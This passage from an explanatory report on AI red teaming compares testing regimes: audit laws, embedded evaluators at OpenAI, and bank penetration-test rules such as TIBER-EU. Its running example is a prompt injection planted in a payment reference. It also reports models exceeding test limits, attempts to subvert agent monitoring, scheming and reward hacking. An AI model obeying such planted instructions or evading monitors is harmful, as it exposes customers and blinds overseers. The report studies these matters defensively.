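An older law, New York City's Local Law 144, shows what can happen when companies must commission audits but have wide freedom to decide whether the requirement applies to them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers certain software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

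The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might violate other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (just under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that they relied on it too little for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

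Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That may be because the software was fair, or because employers with worse results stopped using the software or concluded that the law didn't cover it, and so published nothing. If employers with bad results are more likely to be missing, the published audits can't show how common unfair software is.

The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

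The comparison with AI red teaming has limits, because Local Law 144 requires a set statistical calculation instead of a search for unknown failures. The developers of the most powerful models are also few and well known, so they would find it harder to go unnoticed than an employer with a screening tool. The closer parallel is in what gets tested, since a developer that can't avoid being covered by a law may still have a lot of freedom to choose which risks and which parts of a product its testers examine.

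### How to recognise an exercise's purpose

The same exercise can satisfy a regulator and find a dangerous flaw. Looking at what people arranged before the testing and what they did afterwards is therefore more useful than asking what they intended.

The clearest sign that red teaming serves safety is that a bad result can delay a release. Before testing begins, somebody should be able to name a result that would hold up the launch and a person with the authority to delay it. Feffer and colleagues similarly want teams to state in advance what level of risk they would accept. Red teaming can serve safety without having delayed a launch, because a good product may never reach the threshold. But if a bank has fixed the launch date and nobody on the red team can reach the person who could move it, even an excellent report may come too late to protect the first customers.

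The scope of a test is also good evidence of its purpose, especially when the people who need a pass decided what the testers could touch. They may have had good reasons for the limits, such as a short deadline or a risk that clearly doesn't apply. If they can't give those reasons, or if testers have to ignore a lead just outside the boundary, that is a bad sign. The bank's red team found the payment-reference trick because its brief covered more than the chat window.

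Whether anyone tests the repairs also helps show if red teaming serves safety or compliance. The retest should use the version that customers will use and include some new attacks, since the model may have been trained on the old prompts. A company that mainly wants a certificate has little reason to pay for a retest, because it already has its report. The bank did pay for one, and after the repair its red team sent 300 hostile payment references that its compliance test didn't require.

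## Who should do the testing, with what access?

Suppose the people who found the payment-reference flaw work for the bank. They knew what the chatbot reads because they could ask the engineer who connected it to the accounts. An outside tester with an ordinary login would have had to guess. But the bank pays its own testers' salaries and decides whether anyone else hears about the flaw.

Developers of large models face the same problem on a bigger scale. They can use their own staff, hire a contractor, let outside evaluators work inside the company, cooperate with a government institute or invite the public to test the models.

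| Tester | Knowledge and access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Code, records, colleagues and unreleased models | Low, because the developer employs the testers | Only with the developer's consent |
| Hired contractor | Specialist skill, plus whatever the contract provides | Limited by the hope of more work | Depends on the contract |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Selected internal models, records and staff | Higher, though the developer agrees the terms | A public report, subject to redaction |
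| Government institute | Early access by agreement, and national security expertise | No sales to protect, but often no right to enter | Often leaves the details to the developer |
| The public | Usually just the released product | High | High, within the law and the terms of use |

### Employees and contractors

In-house testers can study a model for months before anyone else sees it. OpenAI's staff found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, which never went on sale, and Anthropic's staff found three break-ins by rereading old private transcripts. Someone with access only to released models couldn't have made either discovery.

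Outsiders can supply skills that the developer lacks. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and asks outside teams to apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these evaluations included tests of deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. A contractor has an obvious reason to please the client, but losing one of several clients does less harm to a specialist than losing a job does to an employee.

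Giving outside testers access to a model also creates risks. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but tests models in the developer's offices and on its systems. METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research each sent one employee to try this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026.

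*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of a monitoring system rather than a model. The system watches the AI agents used inside OpenAI for misaligned behaviour. The two evaluators mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity it covered, and to find out whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. A customer couldn't determine the coverage with any number of prompts, because that requires seeing the company's code and settings.

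OpenAI let the evaluators read its internal codebase and documentation, including the instructions it gives the monitors. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to CNA, both evaluators had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. CNA reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

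The summary appeared on 22 October but covers the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing that system during the exercise. Outsiders therefore know that the system had weaknesses, but have only OpenAI's word that the company fixed them.

The pilot is good evidence that two outsiders with deep access can find new weaknesses in three weeks. It is less clear how much the access contributed, compared with their outside perspective or having time set aside for the work. OpenAI could have tested this by giving a second pair of outsiders less access, or by giving two of its own engineers the same three weeks.

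METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. An exercise like this makes it possible to compare four companies, while the July pilot allowed testers to examine one company's system down to its code.

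Access is of little use to testers who don't have enough time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually got six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

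### The four agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the access an employee would have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to the company's commitments under the White House Accord.

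Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, has the most ambitious brief. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. They will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

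METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample intermediate versions of the model and records of what the model did, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also tentatively agreed to test the monitoring system again. OpenAI intends this test to be broader than the July pilot, but they haven't settled its scope.

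Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score without doing what the scorer wanted. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That information might show whether a bad result can delay a launch.

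Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps correct a training run no longer assesses it purely from the outside.

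### How independent are the assessors?

Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace but pays Transluce nothing else. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. If Transluce asks to see more than the agreement provides, OpenAI decides whether to allow it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

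Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions. It also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's committee would see those results in the unredacted findings, but the public would not see them, even if they included Transluce's most worrying discovery.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the July pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions.

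Apollo's use of interviews is more restricted. It can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. This might deter an engineer from mentioning something embarrassing.

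Critics say these terms break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" thezvi added that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

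Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they will test. The company also said the assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that the industry has no standard yet for embedded evaluation.

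The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce says in its own announcement that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The assessments can still be useful, since the July pilot found weaknesses under tight restrictions too.

The restrictions matter most when an assessor finds no problems. To support the claim that models have *never* attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need to know that the records OpenAI gives it are complete, or at least how OpenAI selected them. Readers should therefore check the access terms first when an embedded assessor reports no problems.

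An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. It may want to keep its access, protect a good relationship or avoid criticising work it took part in. Apollo, for example, has worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's training against scheming. Testing outside the laboratories raises similar questions, as several developers helped sponsor Gray Swan's 2025 contest. These ties don't prove bias, but readers need to know about them. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

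### Government institutes

Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI don't need OpenAI's business. They can also combine computer security expertise with knowledge of national security threats, and in 2025 they found serious flaws that OpenAI then fixed.

Their access came through voluntary agreements, though, so they have some of the same reasons to be tactful as a non-profit does. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed. And an institute free of commercial pressure can still publish very little. NIST, for example, left it to OpenAI and Anthropic to describe the security problems that CAISI had found in their products.

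### The case for inviting the public

Kennedy and colleagues give two reasons for public red teaming. First, developers' own teams tend to use the developer's categories of harm and may not be varied enough to think of others. Second, general lists of harms fit badly with the customs and language of the place where people will use a system. For example, a tester in California might not notice that a joke about somebody's surname is an insult in Jakarta.

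The NIST exercise with the meal planner and the travel assistant was open to any adult US resident. The organisers drew the team for the October 2024 event from the 30 highest scorers, and the team attacked products from four owners that had applied to take part. This is a cheap way to find skilled testers, because organisers give more weight to scores than to CVs.

In the third exercise, organised with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, participants working online and in person looked for bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the results provided data for new benchmarks and showed where more work was needed, and Singapore's government is pursuing that work. They conclude that other countries could use the same approach, and that it would particularly help small companies that can't afford a red team.

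The evidence for better coverage is still thin. The paper describes how the exercises worked in much more detail than what they found, and it doesn't compare the volunteers with an in-house team testing the same products. Several of its writers also work for the organisations that ran the exercises. Owners chose whether to submit their products to the October event, so a company that wanted to hide problems could decline to take part.

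Volunteers seem well suited to problems that depend on language, culture or a variety of ideas, and the Gray Swan contests showed that a crowd can find much that a small team misses. But volunteers can't estimate how much of OpenAI's internal activity its monitors cover. Public exercises and embedded evaluations test different things, so a developer that offers one should still offer the other.

### Protection for uninvited testers

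Public exercises give participants permission to attack. Someone who tests a product without an invitation may break its terms of use even if she reports everything she finds. For example, OpenAI banned the attack that had revealed ChatGPT's training data, and the ban also applied to anyone who wanted to repeat the attack to check the fix.

Kennedy and colleagues cite a proposal to deal with this, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and others. It calls on developers to promise researchers doing good-faith safety work legal protection from lawsuits by the company and technical protection from losing their accounts.

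For the bank, such a promise might cover a student who sends one cent to her own account with a hostile instruction in the payment reference. She would have to use only her own data, stop once she had shown the trick worked, and give the bank time to fix the flaw before she published. Without the promise, she might keep quiet, because the bank can close her account within minutes if it suspects fraud.

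Criminals could claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour has to depend on what people do rather than what they call themselves. Someone who copies other customers' payment records wouldn't qualify, even if she worked at a respected university. A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose servers the researcher accesses, so full protection would need a change in the law. A safe harbour only protects people who test what they can already reach, so it wouldn't give anyone access to OpenAI's codebase.

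### Cost, secrets and a shortage of testers

Some companies object that outside testing costs too much. The July pilot needed two people for three weeks, plus some hours from about a dozen employees, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. It would be a serious expense for the bank, but if the bank's supplier can show good tests of the underlying model, the bank doesn't need to repeat them and could spend the money on testing the connection between the chatbot and its accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI making a similar distinction between investigations that need sustained work on site and those that mainly examine released models or public documents.

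Leaks are a more serious worry. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Escorts and company devices reduce this risk, but evaluators will still remember what they have read. Cooling-off periods may help if they delay a move to a competitor.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer who sees their test questions may train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good arrangement has to protect both sides, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do this. In principle, a sealed computer could run the evaluator's private questions on the developer's private model and release only the score. This suits a fixed test much better than an open-ended search, in which the evaluator may not know what she needs to see until she has read the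 code.

There may also be too few competent evaluators. In 2024, Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees and that its founder, Beth Barnes, doubted anyone had tests good enough for the plans governments were making. METR has since taken part in the assessment of four developers, the Hugging Face investigation, the July pilot and the November agreements. Its expertise is probably one reason it is involved so often, but a mistake in its methods could now affect judgements about several companies.

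The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. People who know how a laboratory works have often worked in one, as Barnes did for three years at OpenAI before she founded METR. Excluding all of them would leave independent evaluators who may not know where to look for problems. It is more practical to disclose such ties, keep evaluators from testing their own recent work, and train newcomers, who can be found partly through public exercises.

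### When the developer can say no

A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it when the findings become uncomfortable. The evaluator can then decline to give an opinion or, if its agreement allows, complain publicly. Either response can embarrass a developer that has advertised the assessment, but neither restores the evaluator's access.

Only an outside authority can change that. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four agreements. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Unlike an embedded evaluator, a court can order a company to hand over relevant records, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and moves slowly.

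Laws can also require outside scrutiny before anything goes wrong, as Illinois will do with its annual audits. These laws must still specify what the outsider may see, because an auditor who could enter the building would learn little about the monitoring system if the company only had to show her its written policy. The company being tested doesn't have to choose all the terms either. Financial authorities already oversee red-team tests of banks and separate the people who attack from those who supervise.

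## What do established red-teaming methods prescribe?

In the European Union, a bank whose failure could endanger the financial system must let a red team attack its live systems at least once every three years. This is called threat-led penetration testing. It is based on intelligence about real attackers, and a public authority supervises it. The red team has at least twelve weeks and finds its own way in, and almost nobody at the bank knows the attack is a test.

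The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on cyberattacks and computer failures in finance, has applied since 17 January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds binding details on the tests DORA requires. The regulation follows TIBER-EU, a method the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes each step, and its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) adapts the method to the large banks the ECB supervises. Both are guidance rather than law.

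The duty normally covers systemically important banks, very large payment firms, and the biggest insurers and trading venues. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test. We will assume that the duty applies to our bank.

### Keeping the defenders in the dark

The bank appoints a control team of a few senior employees to manage the test. The blue team, which defends the bank's systems, normally learns about the test only after the attack ends. The European Commission explains that security staff who expected a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would alter the result. AI evaluators have the same problem when a model recognises an evaluation. The bank can keep its test secret by using code names and telling very few people, but AI evaluators cannot hide a test from the model because the model has to read it.

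An outside company, the threat intelligence provider, studies who might attack the bank and how. The testers then turn its findings into attacks. Banks that the ECB supervises directly must hire outside testers as well, while other firms can sometimes use their own staff. One company may supply both services, but it must keep the two teams separate.

The rules require an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Their company must provide five references from earlier jobs and carry insurance against negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find a team that meets these requirements may hire one that doesn't, if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk.

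The ECB prefers outside testers because they bring a fresh perspective, whereas employees already know what the bank can detect. Outsiders start with less knowledge, so the bank may brief them on its systems. The briefing should contain only what an advanced attacker could have learned with more time and no legal or ethical limits. In the ECB's experience, banks that share more relevant information benefit more from the test.

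The authority assigns a test manager, who checks the bank's choice of testers, approves the main documents and follows the attack from week to week. The bank still runs the test and is responsible for any damage.

### From the first letter to the break-in

The preparation phase starts with a written notice from the authority and lasts up to six months. The bank lists its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. For each system supporting these functions, it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the testers to reach. For card payments, a flag might be to read a stranger's payment records. The bank's management approves the scope, and the authority validates it.

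The intelligence provider then spends about four to six weeks studying the bank as an attacker would, searching for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, lookalike web addresses and revealing posts by employees. It also describes the criminals or states most likely to attack and proposes scenarios for how they might do it. The head of the control team picks at least three. Together, these must include attempts to steal information, corrupt it and put a service out of action. One scenario may use an attack that no real attacker has tried yet.

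After two or three weeks of planning, the attack begins. The testers may send employees fake emails or, with the bank's formal consent and within the law, try to get into a building. They may not bribe, threaten or blackmail anyone, or deliberately interrupt a critical function. Afterwards they must remove their malware and securely delete the passwords they collected. The European Commission also requires "scope and date kill switches". Similar switches would suit tests of AI agents, because agents reached other organisations' systems during several evaluations in 2026.

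If one planned route fails, the testers should invent another, and they may use any part of the bank's computer systems as a way in. They could try a one-cent payment with a hostile instruction in the payment reference, even if nobody had listed payment references or the chatbot beforehand.

If the defences hold or time runs short, the control team can, with the authority's agreement, give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Without one, a team that spent twelve weeks failing to get past the login page would learn nothing about the database behind it. Similarly, if testers of the bank's chatbot can't get a hostile instruction past the new filter, the bank could switch the filter off and see what the model does with the instruction. The report would have to record the leg-up, because a success that depended on it doesn't show that an outsider could have got that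 far.

### Replay, repair and attestation

The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack. They list the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and those that didn't, any leg-ups, and the root causes of their successes. The blue team writes its own report, which matches what it noticed against what the testers did.

The two teams then meet for a replay exercise, in which they go through the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time. In a purple-teaming exercise (red and blue together), they explore alternative attacks and possible defences. AI developers' published accounts rarely describe such exercises, although the engineer who built the bank's payment filter would learn more from talking to the person who got past it than from reading a list of successful prompts.

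The bank also has to write a repair plan that gives the root causes of the weaknesses it covers, the proposed repairs with expected completion dates, the staff responsible and the risks of doing nothing. Once the authority has approved the plan and a summary of the test, it issues an attestation that the bank ran the test properly.

| Stage | Time | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | Approved scope, flags and contracts |
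| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | Profile of likely attackers, at least three scenarios |
| Attack planning | About 2 to 3 weeks | Approved test plan |
| Attack on live systems | At least 12 weeks | Flags reached or missed, log of every action |
| Reports and joint review | Up to 10 weeks | Red and blue team reports, replay, purple teaming |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after the authority has assessed the reports | Repairs with dates and responsible staff |
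| Attestation | No set period | Confirmation that the test met the requirements |

If the bank took the maximum time for the other stages and the minimum for the attack, the test would take about 65 weeks, plus time for the authority's reviews. The attack would take up less than a fifth of those weeks. Much of the rest would be spent deciding what to attack and making sure that people learn from the results and fix the problems found.

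The attestation also lists any critical functions that were in scope but were not tested. Feffer and colleagues wanted AI red teams to publish something similar, but the attestation is intended for other authorities, who can accept the test instead of demanding another.

### A legal duty without a pass mark

The ECB states that a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'". A bank can receive its attestation even if the testers capture every flag, but may not receive it if they capture none because somebody warned the blue team. The test manager can refuse to recognise a test for foul play, gross negligence, a breach of secrecy or unsuitable testers. The ECB can also order the large banks it supervises to repeat a test.

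The bank therefore complies by searching honestly for weaknesses and planning repairs, whatever it finds. This suggests that red teaming need not become a checklist once a law requires it. The finance rules are also much more specific than the EU's AI Act about how to test. Their twelve weeks of attack is three times as long as the 20 business days that are appropriate for most model evaluations under the AI Code of Practice.

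A bank still has reasons to be cautious about what it reveals. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same bank during the test, partly to protect the learning experience. But the ECB also wants the test to serve as "an effective supervisory tool", and the bank's regular supervisors take part in the process. A manager at the bank who expects these supervisors to read about every weakness may choose flags that are hard to reach. The authority's validation of the flags limits this if the test manager understands the bank's systems well enough to object.

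These documents are rulebooks, so they don't show how many break-ins the tests have prevented. The ECB calls the tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". That matters for AI because a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot many times in three years.

### Britain's CBEST

The United Kingdom has used a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* divides a test into initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. The firm being tested hires accredited companies to gather the intelligence and carry out the attack, and a small control group keeps the test secret from other staff.

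The regulators have a stronger role than in the EU's model. They can ask for a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and their teams include supervisors as well as cyber specialists. They use the results to assess the firm's security and then supervise the repairs. This makes findings harder for a firm to ignore, but it also gives the firm more reason to worry about them.

CBEST also examines how well a firm detects and responds to an attack. A bank might learn, for example, that its staff noticed the intruders on the second day but did nothing until the ninth. A red team that only collects harmful replies from a chatbot can't discover this kind of failure.

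The regulators periodically publish themes from recent tests, so firms can learn from weaknesses found elsewhere. Past tests have shown the value of simulating a malicious insider or an attack through a supplier, because defences inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge. The Bank of England (2025) listed greater reliance on AI among the developments increasing the financial sector's exposure to cyber threats.

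Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU would have found the chatbot's bad advice to the widower, because both simulate attackers who want to damage important financial services, and he was a customer with an honest question. An AI red team that adopted either procedure in full would still need other methods to find harm that nobody intends.

### Eight phases for generative AI

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a method designed for AI. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, covers models, applications and agents, as well as interfaces that handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images. It divides the work into eight phases. For the bank's chatbot, they might produce the following:

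| Phase | Possible product for the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Planning | A brief that names the attacker, the limits and the person who can stop the test |
| Reconnaissance | Notes on the underlying model and the tools it can use |
| Attack surface mapping | A list of every text the chatbot reads, including payment references |
| Exploitation | A transcript in which the chatbot shows the fake login link |
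| Persistence | Evidence that the instruction still works the next day |
| Impact assessment | An estimate of how many customers could see the link and what they could lose |
| Reporting | The steps, settings and version that another tester needs to repeat the attack |
| Remediation | A repair and the results of a retest |

One member of the bank's red team happened to think of the payment reference. The team could have found it without luck in the mapping phase, because anyone who listed all the text that reaches the chatbot would have come across it.

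Persistence is an idea from computer security, where an intruder who has broken in tries to keep access. It can apply even to a chatbot that forgets each conversation. The one-cent payment stays in the customer's account history, so the chatbot could read the same instruction whenever she asks about recent payments, even if she has deleted the earlier conversation.

Published AI research often lacks the early phases. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams, which attack ordinary computer systems. None of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or any preparation before the engagement, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The difference in practice may be smaller, since a researcher can plan an exercise carefully without reporting it. Still, few readers could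 learn from those AI papers how to organise a test from beginning to end.

OWASP also emphasises reproducible findings, measurable outcomes and cooperation with the system's defenders. The manual is voluntary, so no authority has to approve the bank's scope or check that a repair was made. The bank could follow all eight phases in two days, or label its old list of prompts "exploitation". A contract with the supplier could set a minimum length for the attack and give someone outside the project the right to question the scope.

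### An international standard in preparation

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, are working on a technical specification for AI red teaming. According to the entry for *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (TS 42119-7, 2025), the specification will apply to all types of AI system. It will define terms and give guidance on identifying risks, choosing objectives, planning and carrying out assessments, reporting findings and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle.

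The TS 42119-7 project reached stage 20.00, the registration of new work, on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, the entry for *Artificial intelligence* (2025) from DIN, Germany's standards body, still listed it as an approved work item. ISO publishes standards at stage 60, so a company that claims to follow TS 42119-7 today can't be referring to a finished standard.

The specification will follow, "as appropriate", the processes in ISO/IEC 29119, a series of software testing standards. A joint group from the AI and software engineering committees is responsible for the specification. The 29119 series separates an organisation's general testing policy from the management of a particular project and from the tests themselves. It describes how to design tests, set up the test environment, run the tests and report incidents.

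Much of this would suit a red team. The bank's testers should record the version of the chatbot, the account they used and exactly what they typed, as software testers do. Designing the tests is harder, because a red team often can't say beforehand what result it expects. The 29119 series allows unscripted testing, and the words "as appropriate" leave room for more of it. If the drafters asked red teams to write down every test case beforehand, they would be standardising something closer to a compliance test.

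Governments have also written guidance. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024, which encourages developers and providers to examine their AI systems from an attacker's point of view. Like OWASP's manual, it is not legally binding.

### What carries over from computer security

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that real attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through a model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of these isn't behaving like an attacker. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent, which used software flaws as well as agent hijacking, fits this argument well.

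They think AI red teams should borrow the practice of describing a specific attacker. Researchers often celebrate a jailbreak without asking whether the attacker could have found the same information through a web search. Another recommendation is to have rules of engagement, which the red team and the system's owner agree on before the test. These set the scope, protect testers who act in good faith and specify when the testers may publish. The bank and its testers could settle most of this in an afternoon, which would avoid a dispute later if the test found something embarrassing.

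Computer security also has an established practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the affected companies agree on who learns about it and when. After OpenAI dealt with the attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data, Google released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this.

Other researchers want separate disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes for AI because they consider AI systems different in kind from ordinary software. They fear that computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and ordinary software. This is a good answer for attacks, but it doesn't help with the widower's case or with a chatbot that gives worse answers in Basque than in Spanish. Sinha and colleagues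 partly concede this by recommending that cyber teams consult psychologists, sociologists or chemists when the harm lies outside their expertise. They also want organisers to protect testers from disturbing material and offer them support afterwards.

Varying outputs make even a simple retest harder. If a conventional exploit worked reliably before a repair and fails afterwards, one retest is often fairly convincing. But if a hostile payment reference worked in 10% of attempts before the bank's repair, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) even if the repair did nothing. The team would need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. A red-team report on a language model should therefore include the attack's success rate, because engineers need it to plan a proper retest. Sinha and colleagues likewise recommend repeated testing under varied conditions.

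Both teams at a bank can usually agree on whether the testers captured a flag, but they may disagree about whether the chatbot was rude, or whether its advice to a grieving customer was dangerous or merely unhelpful. Writing the criteria down in advance helps, but it can also narrow what the testers look for. The bank could use flags for outcomes that anyone can verify, such as the chatbot giving a link to an outside website, and ask a bereavement adviser to read the difficult conversations without a set target.

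Repair is the hardest part of these methods to transfer to AI. Programmers can often fix an ordinary security hole by changing a few lines of code, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known complete fix. Engineers often can't tell why a model failed, so the "root cause" in a TIBER-EU repair plan could be partly guesswork. Developers also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

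Sinha and colleagues give Spectre as an example of this problem outside AI. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in computer processors that nobody can fully patch. The industry blocks the attacks it knows about and adds other layers of defence to make new ones harder to carry out. They recommend the same approach for AI, along with secure designs that don't depend on a perfectly secure model.

They also want teams to record an unpatchable weakness as a class, with each way of exploiting it as a separate entry. For the bank, the class would be hidden instructions in text that strangers can send, and the payment reference would be one entry. The engineers could then close that entry but leave the class open, so next year's testers would know to try other places where the chatbot reads strangers' text, such as a shop's reply to a disputed card charge.

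## What would the proposed reforms add to existing methods?

Most proposals for improving AI red teaming would change what people decide before an attack and record afterwards more than the attack itself. Six are specific enough to try on the bank's chatbot. Much of their content would only bring AI testing up to what European banks already do in threat-led tests, but some ideas, especially those about statistics, have no counterpart in those tests.

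### Questions before, during and after a test

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues turned their criticisms into a list of questions for organisers of red-teaming exercises. Before testing, organisers would write down which version of the model they will attack and which safeguards it has. They would say whether they want a few examples of what can go wrong, a broad search, or an assessment of one particular danger, and why they chose that danger over others. They would also note how many testers come from outside, what each of them knows, and what the group may overlook.

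During the exercise, the organisers record the instructions, the methods, any automated tools and the testers' access to the model. They also ask whether the testers' resources realistically match the attacker's. The bank's testers had two weeks to attack the repaired chatbot, for example, while a scammer has no deadline. Afterwards, the organisers record who may read the report, why they are withholding any details, what the exercise cost, who is responsible for the repairs and how somebody will check that they work.

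Answering all these questions for the chatbot would take a day or two. Asking who is responsible for repairs might have shortened the 71 days one finding spent in the ticket system.

Any answer completes the list, though, even an admission that nobody could reproduce the exercise. Feffer and colleagues leave it to future work to test the list and improve it with the people who would use it. They also point out that none of the six public exercises they reviewed used a crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources. Such a crowd would have less reason to keep returning to the harm that is easiest to elicit, although experts would still have to check the more technical replies.

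### Seven stages of a system's life

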